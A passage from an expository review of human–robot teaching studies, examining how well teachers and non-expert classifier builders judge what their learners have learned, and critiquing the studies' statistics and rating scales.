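In their later puzzle study, Richter and colleagues showed some teachers a score for how well the robot's latest lesson matched what they had meant to teach. These teachers taught the robot 81% of what it needed, compared with 73% for teachers who learned only whether the robot had picked up anything and 68% for those who got neither kind of feedback. The difference between the first two groups was only just statistically significant on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one. Teachers who saw the score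 did not feel they understood the robot any better. When asked whether they had a correct mental model of how it learned, all three groups averaged between 2.0 and 2.3 out of 5.

The researchers who ran the Nao study could teach the robot by all three methods within ten minutes, and by moving its arms in under a minute. They knew the robot would treat a passing bug as part of the lesson, so they could switch the bugs off, put them where they were needed and give just two demonstrations. None of the 31 participants, including the six who called themselves robotics experts, managed to teach sweeping this way. General experience with robots evidently wasn't enough without knowing how this one learned.

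## A sorting learner that follows the wrong rule

The Nao learned unintended links from the bugs on its table, and each teacher had to discover them unaided. Huang and colleagues set up a more controlled version of this problem by building the wrong rule into some of their learners before the lesson began, so they knew exactly what the teachers needed to find out.

The task was tidying up. Three bins stood in the middle of two rings of objects. Objects from the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects from the outer ring belonged in the bin that matched their shape. The teacher picked an object, and the learner saw it go into the correct bin.

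An *unbiased* learner started with no preference among the possible rules. A *nearest-bin* learner started with a strong preference for putting every object in the nearest bin. This proxy works for every inner object and for any outer object that is closest to a bin of its own shape. A *shape-blind* learner could not represent shape, so it could not learn the outer rule from any amount of teaching.

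Each person taught the same kind of learner twice. In the second session, when the teacher picked an object, the learner also moved towards the bin it predicted for that object. Unlike Simon's questions, this left the choice of examples entirely to the teacher.

### How the learner infers a rule

The learners used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's actions. This function is a formula that scores possible actions, chosen so that the person's choices make sense under it. For an object *s* and a bin *a*, a list of features φ(*s*, *a*) records such things as how near the bin is and whether its shape matches. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the weights θ act as a sorting rule. A large weight on matching shape, for example, makes the rule depend heavily on shape.

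The learner assumes that teachers usually choose the best action but sometimes don't:

p(*a* | *s*, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(*s*, *a*))

The probability that a teacher with weights θ puts object *s* in bin *a* rises exponentially with Q, the total reward that follows from that choice. Each placement in this task is independent of the others, so Q is just the reward for that placement. β measures how reliable the teacher is. The teacher picks bins at random when β is zero and almost always picks the best bin when β is high.

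The learner keeps a probability *b*(θ) for each set of weights it considers (there were 1,024 in the online study) and revises it after every example:

*b*′(θ) ∝ p(*a* | *s*, θ) × *b*(θ)

This is Bayes' rule again: weights that made the teacher's choice likely gain probability at the expense of the others.

In an illustration with invented numbers, a nearest-bin learner gives a probability of 95% to "everything in the nearest bin" and 5% to the correct pair of rules. It assigns a 90% chance to the teacher following their own rule and a 5% chance to their choosing each of the other two bins. The teacher then puts an outer object in a bin that has the same shape but isn't the nearest. This choice is 18 times as likely under the correct rules as under the nearest-bin rule, so the probability of the correct rules rises from 5% to 49%. A second example of this kind raises it to 94%. Examples with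 inner objects don't change the probabilities, because both hypotheses predict the same bin.

For a shape-blind learner, every rule that uses shape has a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by anything leaves it at zero.

The learner predicts the bin by averaging over all the rules it still considers and picking the most probable one. It moves faster when that bin is more probable. With the invented numbers, it would head for the nearest bin at 86% of full speed when the teacher picks the first of these outer objects, and at 49% for the second. It would go to the matching bin only for the third, at 85%. A teacher who watched only where it went, and not how fast, would think that the first example had achieved nothing.

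### Mental model discrepancy

After each session, teachers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the learner had correctly learned the inner rule, and did the same for the outer rule. Huang and colleagues compared these ratings with what the learner could do:

mental model discrepancy = rating scaled to run from 0 to 1 − measured performance on that rule

Measured performance is the average probability the learner gives to the correct bin across the objects the rule covers. Suppose a teacher gives the outer rule a 6 on the 1-to-7 scale. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that rating is (6 − 1) / 6 = 0.83. If the learner's performance on outer objects is 0.50, the discrepancy is +0.33, so the teacher overestimated the learner.

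The two scales do not match at either end. A learner that has learned nothing about where an outer object goes still gives the correct bin a probability of about a third, because there are three bins. A teacher who rightly says that it has learned nothing therefore gets a discrepancy of −0.33. At the other end, the nearest-bin learner in the example would put every outer object in the correct bin after two lessons, but its performance on them would be 0.85. A teacher who gave it the highest rating would appear to overestimate it by 0.15.

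The rating also mixes an estimate of performance with confidence. A 6 could mean "it gets most of them right" or "I'm fairly sure it has learned the rule completely". Such questions are common. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that researchers usually measure a teacher's understanding of the robot through surveys after the experiment, with statements such as "I could tell what the robot had learned". Because of these problems, a change in discrepancy between two sessions is better evidence than the exact size of the discrepancy in either one.

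### Simulated teachers

Before recruiting participants, Huang and colleagues simulated the teaching with three bins, 50 objects and three features. The simulated teachers knew exactly how the learner updated its probabilities, but not which probabilities it started with or which features it could represent. Some learners began with a strong preference for the wrong weights, and some ignored one of the features. Others learned separate weights for each bin, so they could not learn a general rule for matching objects to bins.

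Without predictions, the simulated teachers overestimated the learners. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because a teacher who assumes an ordinary learner and infers what it should have learned from the examples will be too optimistic about a learner with a hidden defect. The simulation shows how teachers can overestimate a learner even when they reason perfectly from the lessons, but it doesn't show how often real teachers reason this way.

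When the learners showed their predictions, the most sophisticated simulated teachers soon estimated performance almost perfectly by comparing those predictions with the ones several possible learners would make, including the real one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since a person who has never imagined a shape-blind learner could not make this comparison.

Better estimates led to better lessons only for the learners that started with the wrong preference. The other two kinds couldn't learn the task from any teaching, although an accurate estimate could still help the teacher decide to stop.

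### What 87 people noticed

Huang and colleagues then recruited 87 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and divided them into four groups averaging about 22 people. They asked participants to use as few examples as possible while making sure the learner learned the rules. Three groups each taught one kind of learner, and the fourth taught a nearest-bin learner that always moved at the same speed, however confident its prediction was.

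The table shows what changed when the learner showed its predictions at varying speed. "Smaller" means a statistically significant reduction in the size of the discrepancy.

| Learner | Discrepancy, inner rule | Discrepancy, outer rule | Learner's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Smaller | Smaller | No clear change |
| Nearest-bin | No clear change | No clear change | Better |
| Shape-blind | No clear change | Smaller | Worse |

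In this study, no kind of learner showed a clear improvement in both the teachers' judgement and its performance. Lessons improved only for the nearest-bin learner, whose teachers gave it more outer objects when they could see its predictions. But their ratings of what it had learned did not become measurably more accurate.

Seeing a learner's predictions reduced some of people's errors in judging it. They rated the unbiased learner higher, although it performed about as well as before, so they must have been underestimating it. They rated the shape-blind learner lower on the outer rule, so they had been overestimating it.

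A teacher who can't see what the learner knows and rates every learner as middling will make these two errors. The same habit could give a half-taught learner a roughly correct rating by luck, which may be why predictions made no clear difference for the nearest-bin learner. Huang and colleagues call the results with people "remarkably similar" to the simulations. That is fair for the effects on learning, but the simulated teachers overestimated learners with a wrong starting preference and never taught an unbiased learner that they could underestimate by being too cautious.

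The evidence on performance is weaker than the published significance tests imply. The 87 people each taught twice, which gives 174 final scores, but the test has 1,925 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations it assumes. It therefore seems to count the score after every example as a separate observation, even though successive scores from one lesson depend heavily on each other.

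Showing the prediction at a fixed speed worked about as well for teaching as varying the speed, with no significant difference in the learner's final performance, the number of examples or the share of outer objects. People who saw the fixed speed found it easier to know when to stop, but they tended to overestimate the learner on the outer rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that these teachers assumed the learner was equally confident in every prediction. The scoring may also contribute to the overestimates, since a learner can head for the correct bin every time and still score well below 1.

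### Teaching what the learner cannot learn

People who could see the shape-blind learner's predictions gave it more examples than people who couldn't, and many of the extra examples were outer objects. Huang and colleagues think teachers saw the learner getting the outer rule wrong and kept trying to correct it until they realised they couldn't.

Giving more examples is a reasonable response to a wrong prediction. A learner that is slow to give up a preference and a learner that cannot represent the rule may make the same mistake at first, but more examples will help only the slow one. The nearest-bin learner needed a teacher who kept giving examples. To tell the two kinds of learner apart, the teacher has to give several good examples and check whether the predictions change, which takes some effort.

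The extra effort did not help the shape-blind learner, which performed worse when teachers saw its predictions. The paper doesn't explain why, but the update rule suggests a reason. When an outer object goes to a distant bin because of its shape, a learner that can't use shape has to attribute the choice to something else. It may become less likely to put objects in the nearest bin, and if that change carries over to inner objects, it will damage the rule the learner was able to learn.

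Seeing the predictions also made people less willing to teach the shape-blind learner again. Across all kinds of learner, people found it much easier to tell what the learner didn't know when they could see its predictions. They reported no clear improvement in knowing when to stop, although the fixed-speed group found this easier than the group that saw varying speeds.

### Looking at the bin

In the second study, Huang and colleagues had 17 students aged 18 to 26 teach a PR2, a research robot with a movable head. The student picked up an object and showed it to the robot, which turned its head towards the bin it predicted. The student then put the object in the correct bin. The robot always started with the nearest-bin preference. Nobody told the students what the head movements meant, because the researchers wanted to know whether people would understand them naturally.

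Nine of the 17 did. The other eight thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from or acknowledging the lesson. When the robot looked down at the bin in front of it, the movement resembled a nod. Hardly anyone noticed that the head moved at different speeds.

The nine people who understood showed the robot a larger share of outer objects in the session with gaze, and the robot learned more in that session. Their discrepancy shrank only for the inner rule, which the robot had favoured from the start. They also became more confident that the robot knew this rule, so they had probably underestimated its knowledge before. Their judgement of the outer rule, which the robot initially got wrong, did not change significantly, but a moderate improvement could easily go undetected with only nine people.

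The eight teachers who misunderstood the gaze showed no significant improvement in discrepancy or in the robot's performance. Yet they reported that the gaze made it easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching. Both reported benefits were only just significant at the 5% level, but they suggest that asking teachers whether a signal helped may not reveal whether it did.

A robot movement that looks like a nod of understanding but isn't one could be worse than no signal if it convinces a teacher that the robot has learned the lesson. After reviewing robots that only seemed to learn, Dallas and colleagues warn that such cues can lead teachers to overestimate a robot, and they advise designers to tie the cues closely to what the robot is learning. The PR2's gaze was tied to its learning in this way, but almost half of the students still misread it. A sentence of explanation beforehand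 might have prevented the misreading, but the study did not test this.

### Practice and a simple task

In both studies, the session without predictions always came first. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019), the doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, explains that teachers would otherwise have already seen the learner's limitations and kept them in mind during the session without predictions. But with this fixed order, any improvement in the second session could have come from practice. In the online study, a practice task and a quiz on the sorting rules reduced this risk but could not remove it.

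Two of the results are hard to explain by practice alone. First, ratings of the unbiased learner went up in the second session, while ratings of the shape-blind learner went down on the outer rule. Practice doesn't tell a teacher which learner deserves a higher rating. Second, the eight students who misread the PR2's gaze also had a second session, but they did not improve as the nine others did. This second result is weaker evidence, because the nine may have been more attentive. The predictions therefore probably informed people, but how much of the change they account for is unknown. Measuring that would have required another group that taught twice without predictions.

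Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, avoided both the fixed order and the conversion of ratings into scores. They had 26 people teach a simulated robot to reach goals on a grid. After each batch of five demonstrations, one group watched examples of the robot succeeding and failing, while another group saw none until the end. Everyone then predicted the robot's next move from random squares and the goal it would reach, and rated how certain they were. The study counted each prediction as right or wrong and measured certainty separately. Gu and colleagues conclude that the examples improved the robot's performance and people's understanding of it.

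The sorting task also made the learner's mistakes unusually easy to notice, because teachers knew there were exactly two rules and could check each prediction against the correct bin. But, as with Simon, the teacher still had to pick an object that could expose the mistake, and a person teaching a robot to tidy a real kitchen may never have listed their own rules. Huang and colleagues add that gaze will probably convey less in tasks with more possible actions, where a glance can't single one out as clearly.

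A robot can also direct the teacher's attention by naming what it is unsure about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested this in *Robots That Know What to Ask* with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a mug. The robot asked for more demonstrations in three ways, in balanced order: without explanation, after performing what it had learned, or after naming a neglected feature such as distance from the laptop. People overwhelmingly reported emphasising the feature when the robot had named it, but often picked the wrong one after watching the robot perform.

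The robot's learned behavior improved only when it named the feature, and the gain was about 2% of the range between the worst and best movements. This gain depended on an algorithm that gave extra weight to the named feature in the new demonstrations, and without the weighting, performance fell slightly.

To name a feature, the robot must also represent it. The shape-blind learner could not have asked about shape, but teachers could still notice from its wrong predictions that it wasn't learning the outer rule.

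## Robot arms taught by demonstration: what watching the robot reveals

In the sorting studies, teachers could see which bin the learner would choose. Someone who teaches a robot a movement can watch it carry out the whole task, which seems like a better test. How much the teacher learns from watching depends on where the robot starts, which objects it handles and how long the teacher watches.

### Two small early studies

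Saunders, Otero and Nehaniv (2007), in *Issues in Human/Robot Task Structuring and Teaching*, describe an experiment at the University of Hertfordshire that they expected to be easy. Four people taught a Khepera, a robot 5 cm across with a gripper arm, to lower its arm when a light shone on the robot and keep it raised otherwise. The teachers controlled each movement from a computer, and the robot recorded the movement along with the position of its arm and whether the light was on.

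| Arm | Light | Right action | Did the teachers show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Off | Keep it up | No |
| Up | On | Lower it | Yes |
| Down | Off | Raise it | Yes |
| Down | On | Keep it down | No |

All four taught the same two situations and left out the other two. When they tested the robot by shining the light, it correctly lowered its arm, then raised it again, and kept repeating this while the light stayed on. In a situation it hasn't been taught, this robot copies the action from the most similar one it has been taught. With its arm down and the light on, it copied the action from a situation in which it had been taught to raise the arm.

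The result surprised all four teachers. Saunders and colleagues suggest that they may have assumed the robot, like a human pupil, would do nothing unless told otherwise. The test exposed the mistake only because the light stayed on after the first correct movement. A teacher who switched it off as soon as the arm went down would have seen nothing wrong.

In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task* (2016), Hayes, Moosaei and Riek had 11 people teach the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance, to a small humanoid robot. The robot acknowledged each move with "ok", "alright" or "hmm", and after each limb's sequence it performed what it had learned so far. Eight people said afterwards they had thought the robot understood the dance fairly well until its first mistake. Five mentioned its spoken replies as a reason, although the replies meant only that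 it had registered a movement.

A teacher who thought the robot had understood the earlier moves may well have been right. The researchers had programmed it to make one obvious mistake, by adding or omitting moves, and otherwise to repeat whatever moves it detected. Still, the study suggests that people will take a polite acknowledgement as evidence of learning. Nine of the 11 teachers also believed they had taught well, and four of those nine credited their patience, which has little to do with what the robot learned.

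### Defining a teaching failure

*Teaching Human Teachers to Teach Robot Learners* (Zhao, Howard and Sena, 2018) examines two common faults in people's demonstrations: leaving out parts of the task and repeating what the robot already knows. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) extends this work, defines both faults exactly and reports two experiments.

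They start from the set of all situations the robot should be able to handle, such as every plant in a tray that it has to empty. Two scores follow:

efficacy = situations the robot handles correctly / all situations in the task

efficiency = efficacy / number of demonstrations

*Undemonstrated states* are situations that the robot still can't handle after the teacher has given every demonstration they think it needs. Sena and Howard take these as a sign that the teacher overestimates the robot. An *ambiguous demonstration* is one that barely changes the robot's performance, usually because it is too similar to an earlier one. Sena and Howard take this as a sign that the teacher underestimates how much each demonstration has already achieved. Teachers also make plain errors, such as demonstrating on the wrong plant.

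These interpretations are plausible, but the experiments recorded what teachers did, not what they believed. A teacher may stop because time has run out, or repeat a demonstration because they don't know what the robot has yet to learn. The experiments could have settled this by asking each teacher how many plants the robot could now handle.

### Why one successful replay is weak evidence

When a robot replays the demonstration it has just been given, it starts from the same place and handles the same object. The replay shows the teacher whether the robot can reproduce that demonstration, and often reveals a clumsy demonstration or a faulty gripper immediately. But the teacher can't tell from the replay whether the robot has learned the whole task or only this case, because it will succeed either way.

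In the first experiment, Sena and Howard tested robots from 140 start positions in a grid 20 across and 7 deep. Suppose, for simplicity, that a robot can start from any position within two steps of a demonstrated one, including diagonally. Each demonstration then covers a block of up to 25 positions. One teacher gives four demonstrations side by side in the middle row, starting at the third position from the left. Another spaces four evenly along the middle row, and a third gives eight, spaced evenly along two rows.

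| | Four bunched | Four spread out | Eight spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start positions that work | 40 (29%) | 100 (71%) | 140 (100%) |
| Successful replays from demonstrated positions | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| Successes from the four corners and the centre | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Efficiency | 7.1% | 17.9% | 12.5% |

All three teachers could replay every demonstration and see their robot succeed each time. Testing from five randomly chosen starts would almost certainly reveal a failure in the robot taught with bunched demonstrations. By the formula for random tests, it would reveal a failure in the robot taught with four spread-out demonstrations 81% of the time.

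The corners and centre are a hard test because the corners are farthest from most demonstrations. The second robot succeeded at one of these five positions, so a teacher who used that result to estimate its overall success rate would get 20%, when the actual rate is 71%. The four failures are still very useful for deciding where to give the next demonstration.

### A map of every success and failure

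In the first experiment, thirty people with no background in robotics or machine learning guided a small robot arm by hand through a flat maze, from a start zone to a goal, avoiding two obstacles. Each person taught the task in three sessions. In the session without feedback, they gave as many demonstrations as they felt were necessary and saw nothing of what the robot had learned. In another session, they saw a map after every demonstration showing the robot's path from each of 140 start positions, in green if it succeeded and red if it failed. In the remaining session, they got the same map along with rules, such as to give the next demonstration near the largest group of red paths.

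Without the map, people generally gave too few demonstrations. Seven of the 30 did reasonably well, but most left the robot with large gaps. With the map, everyone got close to full coverage. The rules made no significant difference.

The median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback and 13.4% with the map. A teacher scores 7.6% if the robot can start from 38% of positions after five demonstrations, and 13.4% if it can start from 94% after seven. Sena and Howard call the difference an improvement of about 180%, but 13.4 is 1.76 times 7.6, so the improvement is 76%. Some of that improvement could come from practice, because Sena and Howard do not report varying the order of the sessions.

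The experiment shows that people stop teaching too early when they have to guess what the robot can do, and that they teach well once they know. It doesn't show that watching a robot makes anyone a better judge, because people didn't have to judge what the robot could do when they had a map that showed them, and few real tasks allow such a map.

### Choosing which plants to watch

The second experiment came closer to ordinary teaching. Sena and Howard had 36 people at a plant nursery teach a full-sized robot arm to take plants from a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. Each person taught three sessions of up to 15 minutes, stopping earlier if they thought they had given enough demonstrations. Each attempt by the robot took about 25 seconds, so nobody could watch it try every plant.

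The four groups of nine teachers differed in what they saw the robot do. One group saw nothing until the session was over, and could then pick plants for the robot to try. In the replay group, the robot repeated the task on the plant the teacher had just used for a demonstration. Teachers in a third group chose when to test the robot and on which plant. The last group watched it try the same five plants after every demonstration: the four at the corners of the tray and one in the centre.

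The table gives each group's totals across all sessions. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the published counts, out of 2,700 cases (nine people, three sessions each, 100 plants per session).

| What teachers saw | Mean efficiency | Ambiguous demonstrations | Plants the robot still couldn't handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 12.8% | 54 | 499 (18%) |
| A replay of the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 (23%) |
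| Plants they chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 (18%) |
| Four corners and centre | 23.5% | 6 | 827 (31%) |

People who saw replays gave nearly as many redundant demonstrations as people who saw nothing, which makes sense because a successful replay doesn't show where the robot will fail. But the replay group made no clear errors, while each of the other groups made three or four, so replays may help people notice when they have demonstrated on the wrong plant.

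Teachers who chose their own tests did little better. Sena and Howard conclude that beginners can't be expected to know how to test whether a robot has generalised. The group that could test the robot only between sessions didn't improve with experience either. Its efficiency in the third session was 11.4%, slightly below its average. The delay between demonstrating and testing may be part of the reason. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) describes a system that gives guidance right after each demonstration, on the grounds that teachers forget the details if they have to wait.

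The five-plant test raised efficiency to about 1.7 times the average of the other groups. The figure of 169% is again a ratio, so the gain is about 68%. But if the counts in the last column describe the robots at the end of each session, as the definition of undemonstrated states implies, the people who taught most efficiently ended up with the least capable robots.

The two results are compatible because efficiency is efficacy divided by the number of demonstrations. An efficacy of about 69% and an efficiency of 23.5% imply roughly three demonstrations per session, compared with five or six in the other groups. In the grid example, the teacher who stopped after four well-spaced demonstrations is more efficient than the one who taught the whole task. The reported gain is therefore in how much each demonstration taught the robot, not in how well the robot ended up working, let alone in how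 accurately teachers judged it.

Sena and Howard offer two explanations for the gaps in this group. The teachers may have decided too early that the robot had seen enough, which would mean they overestimated it despite a well-designed test. Or they may have run out of time, since the five attempts after every demonstration took about two minutes, in which case they may have known the robot wasn't ready.

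### When replays do predict success elsewhere

Replays are more informative when they cover the whole task. In *Quantifying Demonstration Quality for Robot Learning and Generalization* (2022), Sakr, Li and colleagues had 27 people guide a robot's arm to press nine buttons on each of two faces of a box. The researchers then calculated the movements the robot would make to those nine targets and to 49 others on the same face. Success on the demonstrated targets had a correlation of .85 with success on the other 49.

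The researchers had placed the nine buttons at the corners, in the centre and halfway between, so most new targets were close to a demonstrated one. Every teacher had to demonstrate the same positions, and nobody could leave out part of the box. Teachers differed in how well they moved the arm, and a bad movement makes the robot do worse on both old and new targets. The teachers in the maze and at the nursery chose where to demonstrate, so their robots could also fail because of gaps in the demonstrations, which replays do not reveal. Even for the box, the correlation is for all nine replays together, and a teacher who watched only one would know much less.

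### Replaying a skill and predicting what comes next

*Teaching the Teacher* (Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues, 2026) asked people directly how well they thought their robot would do. Forty-eight people taught a robot arm to set a table and to mix potting soil, with up to 40 minutes for each task. They broke the work into skills, such as scooping from a bucket, demonstrated each skill once by moving the arm, and then arranged the skills in sequence for each task.

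All participants could replay single skills or whole recipes on the real robot, and a quarter of them had no other feedback. Another quarter also had a headset that showed an animated robot performing the skill in the room, on up to four objects at once. The third group had a language model's written comments on their list of skills and their demonstrations instead of the headset, and the fourth group had both.

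The researchers then ran the finished recipes and counted how many steps the robot completed. Of the six tasks in each setting, people had known two while teaching, two were those same tasks with the objects moved, and two were new.

| Feedback | Known tasks | New tasks | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 33% | 18% | 6% |
| Replay and headset | 43% | 28% | 25% |
| Replay and written comments | 46% | 32% | 16% |
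| All three | 66% | 57% | 44% |

Robots taught with replay alone could do almost nothing once the objects had moved. One possible reason is that some teachers hadn't linked their skills to the objects, and the replay didn't reveal this. Suppose a teacher moves the arm to a point five inches above the sand bucket. If the teacher links the skill to the bucket, the robot will go to five inches above it, wherever the bucket is. Otherwise, the robot will return to the same point in the room. The two skills look identical in a replay until someone moves the bucket, just as the agent that had learned to get the coin and the one that had learned to head right looked identical in training. The paper does not report how many failures had this cause.

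These robots completed only a third of the steps even in tasks that their teachers could replay as often as time allowed, so hidden gaps can't be the only problem. Some teachers must have seen failures they couldn't fix, and one complained of not understanding "why it's not doing what I said". Seeing a robot fail is good evidence that it hasn't learned, but it may not show the teacher what to change.

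For each task, people rated four statements from 1 to 5, such as "The robot will succeed at accomplishing the task with the recipe I created". Moorman and colleagues divided the sum of the ratings by the highest possible total and compared the result with the share of steps the robot completed. The gap between prediction and performance was significantly smaller for people with all the feedback than for people with replay alone, both over all tasks and on the new and rearranged ones. The groups did not differ significantly on the known tasks.

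As with the Simon robot's questions, this result could come from better robots rather than from feedback improving people's judgement. Someone with no opinion who rated every statement 3 would be predicting that the robot completes 60% of the steps. That prediction is 41 points off for the average robot in the replay group, which completed 19%, and 4 points off for the average robot in the group with everything, which completed 56%. The same answers would also produce a larger difference between the groups on the new and rearranged tasks than on the known ones, which fits what the researchers found.

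The scale also distorts low predictions. A teacher who was certain of failure and gave the most pessimistic answer to every statement would still be predicting 20%. "I don't know" counted as zero, so if the researchers left those answers in the total, a teacher with no idea would appear to be predicting complete failure. The gap doesn't show whether a prediction was too high or too low, and the paper gives no average predictions, so we can't tell how many people overestimated their robots. Some did at first. One participant with the headset recalled, "I already thought it was going to work", but the animation showed otherwise.

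How often people replayed skills on the real robot had almost no correlation with how well it later performed (.03), whereas headset use had a weak positive correlation (.21). Teachers who are struggling may replay skills more often, which could hide a benefit of replaying. Replays also take time, and one participant who had every kind of feedback found them too slow for repeated trial and error in the time available.

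The headset can also mislead the teacher, because its animation shows every grasp succeeding. If the real gripper would miss a fork by a centimetre, the teacher still sees the animated robot carry the fork to the plate. A run on the real robot would reveal the miss, but only for that fork in that position.

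## People who train their own classifiers

Someone who trains a classifier often sees only a score, such as the percentage of examples it labels correctly, whereas someone who teaches a robot can watch it move. In *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018) studied how people without formal training in machine learning build models for their own work and hobbies. They interviewed 14 of these non-experts, including software engineers, managers, a botanist and an artist, as well as 10 professional consultants who had helped some of them. They also surveyed another 98 non-experts online.

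None of the 14 expressed any doubt that their models were valid, regardless of their experience or whether they could see how the model worked. They trusted the results more than their consultants did. Almost all the non-experts treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success, and most considered the job finished once the accuracy was "good enough". None mentioned overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. Yang and colleagues report "a number of cases" in which people put a model into use because its accuracy "looked good", unaware that it probably suffered from problems such as bias or overfitting.

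Yang and colleagues did not test the models on new data, so these interviews don't show how often the non-experts were wrong. Some of the models may have been adequate. One developer trained a classifier to recognise sounds in his home, such as the ding of the microwave. It worked well only there, but he didn't need it anywhere else. Others built a model mainly to learn something about their data and never relied on its predictions.

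The consultants were much more suspicious of their own work. They checked the data and the model at several stages and watched a new model for weeks after it went into use. They also thought clients trusted a model more when involved in building it, so they showed clients the current version at every round of debugging. If the consultants are right, involvement could raise a client's trust in a bad model as well as a good one.

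### What 95% accuracy can hide

Suppose a manager wants to predict which of 1,000 machines will break down next month, and 50 of them will. The manager has two classifiers to choose from:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns predicted | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 87% |

Classifier A never predicts a breakdown, so it is right about all 950 machines that keep working and has 95% accuracy. A manager who looks only at accuracy will choose it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of breakdowns that a classifier gets right and the share of working machines that it gets right. Classifier A gets 0% of the breakdowns and 100% of the working machines right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

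A lopsided set of tests can cause the opposite mistake. Yang and colleagues found that non-experts tend to choose only positive examples as test cases. If the manager tests only on machines that broke down, a classifier that predicts a breakdown every time will score 100%, although it is right about only 5% of all machines.

Repeated attempts can also inflate the score. The non-experts adjusted their algorithms until the accuracy was high enough. Suppose someone tests ten versions of a classifier on 50 examples, and each version is really 80% accurate. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average, through luck alone. On new examples, that version will score about 80%.

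Some newer software is designed to protect people from these errors. *EasyClassifier* (2026) describes a program for researchers who don't code, which explains balanced accuracy to them as they work. The program deliberately leaves out automatic tuning, and users who need it are advised to use other software and allow for the extra selection. But judging a classifier probably hasn't become easier as quickly as building one has. *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes classifiers that researchers can build with a language model, and acknowledges that judging them beyond a spot check still takes some knowledge of machine learning.

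Evaluations of tools for building classifiers don't necessarily measure how well people judge the classifiers they build. In *CUVE* (2026), 16 people built classifiers with a visual tool and with Python code, then said which they preferred and how the two differed. A person could prefer one tool and still misjudge the accuracy of both classifiers.

### Trying the classifier out

A person can also judge a classifier by using it. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011), in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, studied seven composers, 21 students and a professional cellist who trained models to respond to gestures. Their software could retrain a model in a few seconds and offered two ways to evaluate it. One was a live trial, in which the person made a gesture and saw or heard the result. The other was cross-validation, in which the software set aside some training examples,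 trained the model on the rest, tested it on those set aside, and repeated this until it had used every example once for testing.

People used live trials far more than cross-validation. The composers never used cross-validation. The students averaged 4.8 live trials and 1.0 cross-validations per task. The cellist averaged 5.4 and 1.8, but the study required her to try every version live.

The cellist's results show that live trials can reveal faults that cross-validation misses. She was teaching the software to recognise bow movements from sensors in the bow, and she rated each version from 1 to 10 after trying it. Fiebrink and colleagues later calculated the correlation between her ratings and cross-validation accuracy for six tasks. It was positive for two (.65 and .93) and negative for four (from −.44 to −.74). Some of these correlations may come from as few as three versions, so the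 exact values mean little. But the researchers found or suspected a fault in the early training examples for all four tasks with negative correlations.

In one task, every example of one class had the wrong label. The classifier learned the wrong labels easily and did well in cross-validation, but it was useless. In the other three, the cellist had probably changed something else along with the movement she was trying to teach, such as the string she played. If she records all her upward strokes on one string and all her downward strokes on another, the classifier can learn to recognise the string instead of the direction. Cross-validation will still give it a nearly perfect score, because the examples set aside for testing have the same flaw, but it will fail when she plays an upward stroke on the other string. Adding examples of both directions on every string makes the task harder, so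 the score may fall while the classifier gets better.

The cellist was well placed to find such faults because she was going to use the classifiers herself and knew how she would play. She eventually rated six of her eight classifiers 10 and the other two 9. These are her own ratings, so they don't measure how often the finished classifiers were right.

The students also gave an average of 4.9 out of 5 to the statement that their classifiers were reliable and 4.6 to the statement that their models had learned what they wanted. All of them later used the software in a concert. But 12 of the 21 had changed their minds about which gestures to use, either because the model could not learn the ones they had planned or because it did something useful with others. These changes partly explain why the models did what the students wanted.

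In music this is usually harmless, and the composers even valued models that surprised them. Yang and colleagues' non-experts also changed their goals when their data or accuracy fell short. That is sensible if the new goal is still useful, but a recruiter who needs good candidates can't switch to looking for whatever the classifier can find.

### Test photographs that resemble the lessons

A live trial is informative only if it differs from the training examples in ways that matter. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2020), 100 online workers each trained an image classifier to tell apart three similar objects, such as three jars of spice. They took 30 training photographs of each object, then tested the classifier with five new photographs of each. The researchers asked for a classifier that would recognise the objects "anywhere, anytime, for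 anyone", and promised a bonus for passing a test of this.

The table shows how many of the 100 people varied each aspect of their photographs for at least one object.

| What varied | Training photographs | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 65 | 57 |
| Viewpoint | 63 | 49 |
| Background | 39 | 21 |
| Lighting | 19 | 6 |
| None of these | 23 | 30 |

Most people understood that variety matters, but they used less of it in testing than in training. Seventy-nine tested every object against an unchanging background. If someone photographs the cumin on the stove and the curry on the table, the classifier may learn to tell the stove from the table, and more photographs in the same places won't reveal this. One participant suspected a similar problem, that the classifier might confuse a black stove behind the curry with the black cap of the cumin jar. Others misunderstood what the classifier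 needed. Five said after training that the photographs should be consistent, and some assumed that the classifier would read the labels.

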